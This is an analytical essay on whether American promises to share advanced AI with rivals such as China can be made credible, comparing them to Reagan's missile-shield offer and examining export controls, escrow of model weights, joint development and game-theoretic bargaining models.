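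None of the three steps gives China any technology. Amodei wanted more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In November he described the third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

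Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China's Global Times called the September plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so it would probably have attacked any American plan. But it also had grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wrote in his January essay that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A Chinese official who had read that would have trouble believing that the same coalition would later be generous.

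### What the two governments offer

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, proposes exporting American chips, models and software to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". This is an offer to sell on a political condition, and the alliance is meant to beat China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House did agree that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would share warnings much as the failed data center near Moscow would have done.

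China's public position sounds more generous. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched an initiative declaring that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposing exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation and said China would share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. He did not say which systems China would share or when. China is also behind the United States in the most advanced AI, so it has no monopoly to give up, and its promise would not be seriously tested unless it took the lead.

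| Promise or proposal | What would be shared | With whom | When | On what condition | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, on benefits (2018) | The benefits of AGI, in an unstated form | Everyone | Once AGI exists | OpenAI has influence over its deployment | Perhaps two state attorneys general |
| OpenAI's charter, on assistance (2018) | OpenAI's help, and an end to its competition | A rival project | When the rival is close to AGI | The rival is safe and shares the right values; the two agree on terms | Perhaps the same officials |
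| Altman's principles (April 2026) | Use of OpenAI's systems | As many people as possible | From now on | OpenAI keeps the principle | Nobody named |
| Amodei's coalition (2024) | The benefits of powerful AI | Supporters first, adversaries last | After the coalition has a lead | Support; adversaries stop competing | Nobody |
| Amodei's pacing plan (September 2026) | Access for evaluators, then coordination on safety | Evaluators, other democracies, then China | Evaluators at once; the rest undated | Export controls on China stay | Nobody yet, though evaluators could report a breach |
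| US action plan (2025) | Chips, models and software, for sale | Allies and partners | From now on | Joining an American alliance | Buyers, as far as contracts and US export law allow |
| Chinese statements (2023 and 2025) | Experience and products | Mainly developing countries | Undated | Unstated | Nobody |

### What they share now

Gorbachev judged Reagan's offer by what the United States was already refusing to sell, which included equipment for milk factories, something no country needs to build a missile shield. Promises to share advanced AI look even less credible by this test, because the United States is refusing to sell goods that are needed to build it. Leading AI requires a great deal of computing power, and since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI.

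The controls have large gaps. According to NDTV, Trump has kept them on the best chips but is open to selling China Nvidia's weaker H200, and Chinese companies can rent top American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. Countries often respond this way when they expect a supplier to cut them off, and it suggests that China might not want to rely on shared American AI either.

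American companies also restrict access. OpenAI blocked its developer services in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Officials from both governments and American developers have argued about distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. American officials call this theft when Chinese companies do it without permission.

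Companies restrict some models for almost everyone. Anthropic at first gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. These limits are weaker evidence against a promise to share with a rival state, because they also apply to American hobbyists.

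Other developers already publish some of their models' weights, the learned numbers that anyone can use to run and modify a model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot do this for leading models, and Meta and OpenAI have done it for some of theirs. Published weights can't be recalled, so a developer that releases them has permanently kept that part of its promise. But companies that are behind gain customers by giving models away, and the leaders have mostly kept their best ones private. A developer may also have a much better model by the time it feels safe giving one away. OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but it released them that year, and Altman now calls the worry misplaced.

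None of this shows that the promises are false. Amodei's coalition needs a lead before it has anything to bargain with, so it would withhold chips even if it intended to share later. Because a coalition that planned to keep its monopoly would also withhold them, a follower can learn little from the export controls alone about whether the coalition intends to share.

### The case for withholding

Amodei's argument about chips depends on timing. In January, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during that period (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, a delay of a few years would be very valuable, and sharing early would lose that delay. He has also backed stronger protection against model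 theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The danger of misuse is another reason to limit sharing, even with friends. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal exploit it. Giving defenders the model first gives them time to make repairs. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. A developer that discovers a danger after publishing a model's weights cannot recall them. It would be hard to justify releasing such a model just to prove good faith.

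These are strong reasons to withhold particular models for a time, but weaker reasons to seek the largest possible lead over another nuclear power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing as a table of payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject this case because it leaves out risks that racing makes worse, including loss of control over AI and preventive war. They argue that a country might attack to stop its rival from getting AGI, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate it. They also doubt that getting AGI first would bring complete domination. If they are right, the leader has less to gain from a monopoly and the follower has less to fear from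 a broken promise.

The security reasons for withholding advanced AI also have no obvious end date. More capable AI is more dangerous when misused, so those reasons may be stronger when the promised benefits are supposed to be shared than they are now.

### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a different kind of promise to the White House. Their eight voluntary commitments covered matters such as testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and reporting to the public. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

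*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

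The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure fits their other numbers. Of the 16 companies, eleven met none of the three indicators, three met two each, and the remaining two can have met only one each. That makes 8 indicators met out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

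A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have kept its word in private, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some of the high scores are generous, since several companies got credit for labeling AI-made images and sound although they had no models that made any. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done the same without them.

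These commitments are a poor guide to whether a company would share a decisive technology. Most had to be kept right away, by the managers who had made them, and required little sacrifice. Publishing a safety report, for example, doesn't stop a company from selling the model. The commitment to guard model weights is nearly the opposite of a promise to share them. A weak record on easy promises is a bad sign for harder ones, but a good record would not have been very reassuring.

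In 2023, OpenAI committed to give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. This is a closer comparison because computing power was scarce and the company could have used it for products. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that OpenAI never kept this commitment, and the company disbanded the research team in 2024. This is only one case, but a promise to share would face the same kind of pressure to put scarce resources to other uses.

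### How AI differs from a missile shield

SDI did not exist, so Reagan could not hand over any of it. AI companies can share something each year, and a follower can check whether they do. A model is also cheap to copy because it fits on a few hard drives, whereas a second missile shield would have cost as much as a fleet of ships. That removes one excuse for not delivering, but the follower would still need chips to run the copy, and under present policy the United States would withhold them.

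AI companies also have a financial reason to share, because they make money from each customer who buys access to their models. Reagan, by contrast, had to argue that sharing a shield would serve American interests. The profit motive makes a promise of wide access easy to believe for ordinary uses, such as writing software or answering medical questions. The promise is harder to believe for uses that would give one country power over another, which are the ones a rival government cares about.

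China also depends less on a promise than the Soviet Union would have after scrapping its missiles. NDTV reports that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap with American models, often at a fraction of the cost. That makes a monopoly less valuable to the leader, though the September plan would counter this by protecting the lead.

Other differences make a promise to share AI harder to believe. Most people use the strongest models through the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off access within hours. A Soviet shield built from American designs would have kept working after a dispute, but a country that ran its hospitals and tax office on an American model would be vulnerable to a cutoff for as long as the arrangement lasted.

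The leader can also technically keep its promise by sharing old models. Suppose it releases each model six months late. If its models become 50 percent more capable every six months, the follower always has about 67 percent of the leader's capability. If AI speeds up the research and capability triples every six months, the follower has 33 percent, so the same delay makes the shared model much less useful. Amodei believes this kind of acceleration has begun.

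Many of these promises come from companies, which may not be free to keep them. Unlike Reagan, Amodei and Altman have no term limits, but their boards can dismiss them, as OpenAI's briefly did with Altman in 2023. The US government can also forbid an export regardless of a company's charter. Soviet officials had to ask whether the next president would agree with Reagan, but Chinese officials also have to ask whether a company's next chief executive would agree with the current one, and whether the chief executive and the president would agree with each other.

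Finally, the same model can be used to attack and defend, and these uses overlap much more than the Soviets feared they would in space weapons. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and answer only defensive requests. But then a Chinese ministry that wanted to check its software for flaws would have to send it to an American company, which would see the flaws first.

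## How a promise to share AI could be made believable

A follower can doubt a promise to share AI because the leader may be lying, a later government may refuse to deliver, the system may be out of date when it arrives, or the leader may use its advantage to attack before delivering anything. Researchers have sketched designs that address some of these doubts, but the work is at an early stage. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed mechanisms for credible benefit sharing among the open research questions.

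### What the follower would keep

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three things a leader can share: the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. A follower worried about a broken promise would also ask what it would still have if the leader stopped sharing.

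| What the leader shares | What the follower keeps if the leader stops | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chips, until they are obsolete | They help the follower build a rival system |
| Rented computing time | Past results | The leader can cut it off in a crisis |
| Training methods | All the knowledge | Worth little without chips and engineers |
| Access through the leader's servers | Past answers | The follower comes to depend on the leader |
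| Model weights | The model, for good | The leader cannot recall a dangerous model |
| Money | Whatever has arrived | It cannot buy AI that the leader refuses to sell |

Arrangements that reassure a follower tend to worry a leader. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud computing that the provider can adjust or withdraw access as needed, but a rival government would dislike cloud computing for the same reason. They also warn that a country that plans around promised benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the leader withdraws them.

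Money is the easiest of these to promise early. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once had a similar rule, which capped its investors' returns and sent any excess to its nonprofit parent. The rule cost OpenAI little while huge profits were remote, but soon after they began to seem possible, the company dropped it to attract investors when it restructured in 2025.

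### A promise not to attack

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is the fullest study of how the United States could make a promise about AI believable. It considers a promise not to "trample" rivals, meaning to use powerful AI to threaten their survival, rather than a promise to share AI. Patell and Guest do not claim that AI will give any country this power, but they worry that a rival might expect this and start a war to prevent it.

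In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader makes a gesture that requires some sacrifice, and the rival then decides whether to go to war at once or wait. If the rival waits, the leader gets its powerful AI and chooses whether to dominate.

Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war and that domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war, and an aggressive one would accept up to 70. Sunk and installment costs therefore can't distinguish the two here, because the aggressive leader would accept any loss that the restrained leader would.

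This result depends on both kinds of leader being equally averse to war. A restrained leader willing to give up 80 to avoid war could make a sacrifice that the aggressive leader would not match. But the rival would then have to know how averse the leader was to war, which is about as hard to judge as the leader's intentions.

Penalizing a leader only if it attacks works better. If the penalty is at least 50, neither kind of leader attacks, so the rival doesn't need to find out which kind it faces. The power shift problem remains, though, because the penalty has to be that large when the AI arrives.

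The leader's intentions may also change. Suppose the rival believes the present leader completely, but thinks there is a probability p that the leader will turn aggressive before the AI arrives. If an attack would cost the rival V and a war now would cost it c, it waits only if

p ≤ c / V

If V is 100 and c is 20, the rival will start a war even with a president it trusts when the chance that a later president will think differently is more than 20 percent.

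Both problems carry over to sharing. A leader that plans to keep a monopoly will spend money to look generous if that stops its rival from racing. And a follower that turns down an offer to share only has to keep building its own AI, which is much less harmful to it than a war. If it would lose 5 units by refusing and 100 by trusting wrongly, it could tolerate at most a 5 percent chance of betrayal. But it would usually lose less from a missed delivery than from an attack, which makes trust easier.

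Promising to share AI also has some advantages over promising restraint. Everyone can see a missed delivery on the day it was due, whereas a rival might not learn that the leader had abandoned restraint until the attack came. The leader can keep a promise to share by handing over a model once, but it must keep a promise of restraint indefinitely. Sharing also makes the rival harder to overpower, because the rival then has comparable AI of its own.

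For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, and the Pentagon could give up the waivers that let it hide some secret programs from most of Congress. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough.

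Promises to share can also stall over administrative details, as the joint data center near Moscow did over taxes and liability. A leader that meant to deliver could settle these, along with the export license and the budget, on the day it signed. A successor who wanted to break the promise would then have to repeal something instead of just doing nothing.

### Deposits in other hands

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable until the others have met their conditions. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which released the money once the American hostages had left Iran. The two governments did not have to trust each other, partly because anyone could tell whether the hostages had left.

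Patell and Guest propose that the United States deposit money, other assets or computing power, which it would lose if it broke its commitment. This is a reducible cost in Quek's classification. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with the proposal.

It is unclear when the United States should get its deposit back, since an aggressive government could wait for the refund and then attack. The best proposed answer is a deposit that never has to be returned because its owner can keep using it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A promise to share AI mostly avoids the problem of when to return the deposit, because the leading country can get it back once it has shared the AI.

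The size of the deposit is harder to set. In the earlier example, the leader had to risk losing at least 40. If the monopoly turns out to be worth 180 instead of 90, the minimum rises to 130, and by then the original deposit might be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit over time or, more speculatively, using things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Chips have an advantage over cash here because they become more valuable as AI does, at least until newer chips replace them.

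Finally, an aggressive United States with powerful AI might take the deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike the holder and the rival at once. I expect the weak point of a promise to share would be whether the holder has the nerve to act.

The host country would have to confiscate a superpower's property over a late delivery. American companies already build data centers in the Gulf, but the governments there depend on the United States for weapons and protection, so China would hardly regard them as neutral.

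Depositing the model weights, which Patell and Guest do not suggest, would be a more direct way to back a promise to share, because the escrow would hold what was promised. The leader could encrypt each new model, store the file in a third country, and split the key among itself, the follower and a neutral government so that any two could open it. If a later president refused to deliver, the follower and the neutral government could still open the file.

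The follower would still need to know that the file contained the promised model. The neutral government could let the follower test the model before sealing the file, but no test could show that the leader hadn't kept a better one for itself. Each deposit would also give spies another place to steal a model from. And if the leader discovered that a deposited model was dangerous, it could not stop the other two from releasing it.

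### Building or controlling AI together

Joint development would remove the delay between promise and delivery. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) covers several such proposals, including a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would do the most advanced AI work in one shared institution and ban it everywhere else. The follower's scientists would see each model as the institution built it, so sharing would not depend on a later president keeping a promise.

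Members would also learn how to build the next model, and a country that left could take that knowledge with it. Every member would have to believe that the others had no secret laboratory. In 1986 American officials feared that Moscow could use joint control of a missile shield to get around it. Partners sharing AI would not have to agree on who controls a single system, because each could take home a copy of the model. But each could then retrain its copy for attack.

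Chips are harder for governments to copy, so they are a better target for joint control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a council that limits how much computing anyone uses to train AI. They want to halt the technology because they think it could cause human extinction. As a side effect, the treaty would greatly reduce the future monopoly that makes a promise to share hard to believe.

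The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, at first with inspectors on site. Counting chips is much easier than judging a future president's intentions. But better algorithms can produce a more powerful model from a small training run, so the treaty also restricts research, and inspectors would have to check compliance with those limits through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will does not exist.

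Countries could also cooperate on particular problems without pooling their models. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of two countries whose AI agents develop a vaccine against the same new pathogen. The countries could do this without revealing sensitive genetic data to each other by using secure multiparty computation, a technique for calculating a joint result from inputs that stay private. This protects secrets well, but it gives the follower a vaccine without improving its ability to make the next one.

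### Limits built into the leader's systems

The leader could also try to make its AI incapable of attacking the follower. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader would build models that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

Developers do not know how to make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply retrain a model to comply. A rival would have to verify that the models it knew about had the limits and that there were no models it didn't know about, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. A model that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries useful to weapons designers, or help build a successor without the limits. Special chips might one day enforce some of the rules, but their proponents think the technology could take several years to develop.

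Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which might have eased Gorbachev's fear of weapons in space. But such a weapon has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself over the rival's territory would be simpler, since it only has to determine its own location.

These limits reduce what the follower could lose while it waits, so it needs less confidence in the promise, even though none of them gives it any technology.

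### A rival that is not sure

Patell and Guest think reassurance is very hard if the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. They consider such certainty unlikely. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against anybody. The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the reassurance only has to last until then.

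Suppose the rival will go to war if it thinks the chance of trampling is above 20 percent. If it thinks the advantage has an 80 percent chance of being possible, and that the United States would then have an 80 percent chance of getting it, Washington must persuade it that the chance of hostile use is no more than about 31 percent. If the rival puts each of the first two chances at 50 percent, it will hold back even if it thinks hostile use is 80 percent likely. Modest measures can therefore be worth taking, especially early, while the rival still has these doubts.

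A follower that doubts whether the leader will ever have decisive AI has less to fear from a broken promise to share it, but also less reason to make concessions in return for a share. Soviet engineers' doubts about SDI similarly reduced the value of Reagan's offer.

### A cyber model in two years

A leader can also start by sharing what it has now. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting low-risk sharing immediately. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) suggests that government AI safety institutes could exchange evaluation tools and test results. In space, the United States already gives China tracking data to prevent satellite collisions. These exchanges are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether a leader would give a rival anything it would rather keep.

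A defensive cyber model would be a harder test. Suppose the leader promises to give the follower, in two years, a model that finds flaws in software so that the owner can repair them. In return, the follower keeps its own AI training below an agreed size. Each quarter, the follower loses 5 by holding back and the leader gains 6.

Under a bare promise, the follower holds back for eight quarters and loses 40 before it receives anything. If the finished model is worth 56 to it, it has to be about 71 percent sure of delivery for the deal to be worthwhile. By the time the model is due, the leader has already gained 48 and will gain nothing more by delivering it. If the two sides signed in November 2026, the model would be due in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election.

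Under quarterly delivery, the leader hands over its current version on the first day and a new one every three months. The follower gains 7 from each version and the leader loses 3, mainly because the follower might misuse it. If a version does not arrive, the follower's limit on training lapses automatically. The table shows each side's total gain or loss if the other breaks the agreement.

| End of | Bare promise: follower, if the leader backs out | Bare promise: leader, if the follower cheated that quarter | Quarterly delivery: follower, if the leader backs out | Quarterly delivery: leader, if the follower cheated that quarter |
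|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | −5 | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| Month 12 | −20 | +18 | +8 | +6 |
| Month 24 | −40 | +42 | +16 | +18 |

With the bare promise, the follower takes all the risk, and the risk grows every quarter. If the leader instead delivers a version each quarter, the leader takes the risk, and it stays small. The leader also has a reason to continue, because with each version it gives up 3 and gets restraint worth 6 in return. A new president would face the same choice, and the follower would learn his decision within three months.

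The follower is tempted to take a version and secretly train a large model anyway, which saves it 5. If the leader catches it at the end of the quarter, the follower loses a net gain of 2 in every later quarter, so it does better by being honest only if it expects at least three more quarters. A fixed end date is therefore a mistake. In the sixth quarter of an eight-quarter deal, only two remain, so the follower does better by cheating. A leader that foresees this will not deliver that quarter, which makes the fifth quarter the last, and the same reasoning then rules out each earlier quarter. An open-ended agreement that either side can leave at the end of a quarter avoids this problem.

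Quarterly delivery still can't guarantee that the leader will share the most important model. If a later quarter's model is worth more than all the earlier ones together, the leader may stop sharing before delivering it, but at least the follower would not have given anything in return for that model in advance.

### What early sharing could cost the leader

The obvious objection is that the leader would be arming its rival, and that a cost of 3 per version is far too low. In a summary of their report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge that defensive applications likely carry fewer risks than some other forms of sharing. That judgment is easier to accept for a system that detects pandemics than for one that finds ways to break into computers.

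The leader can reduce the danger by giving each version to its own defenders some weeks before the rival gets it. It can also keep the weights and let the rival use the model only through a controlled interface, which Dennis and colleagues call structured access. Neither measure removes the danger completely, because many organizations take months to install software fixes. But if the rival's own models are only a few months behind, refusing to share protects those organizations for only a few months.

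Sometimes the leader will have a good reason to hold back a version, but the follower will not be able to tell a justified delay from a broken promise. The agreement could let outside evaluators approve a delay, and it could require the leader to deliver something else in the meantime. A dishonest leader would use this clause too, so delays would have to be rare and short.

Sharing could also expose weaknesses, because a rival that can query the model freely can learn which flaws it misses, and the leader may rely on the same model. Reagan's officials had the same worry about the missile shield, but the risk is smaller with software. A repaired flaw stays repaired even if the enemy knows exactly how the model found it, while a shield has to stop every new missile. To keep the follower's software off the leader's servers, the two sides could run the model in a third country on sealed machines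 that both had inspected, if they could agree that the seals worked.

The last objection is that sharing speeds up the race. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggesting that shared technology can narrow the gap and draw in a country that would otherwise have stayed out. Suppose a trailing country has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs 15. Racing has an expected value of −5, so the country stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 25 percent, the expected value becomes 10, and it races. If the leader also offers it benefits worth 20 on the condition that it stays out, staying out is the better choice. The benefits must be conditional, because a country that received them either way would take them and race.

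A leader should therefore prefer to share finished uses of AI over chips or training methods, which help a rival build the next system. The cyber model falls between the two, because a model that is good at finding flaws is probably good at writing software, including software for training AI. The leader could limit this help by returning only a list of flaws and repairs. That would also give the follower fewer answers to train its own model on, but it would deliver less of what the leader had promised.
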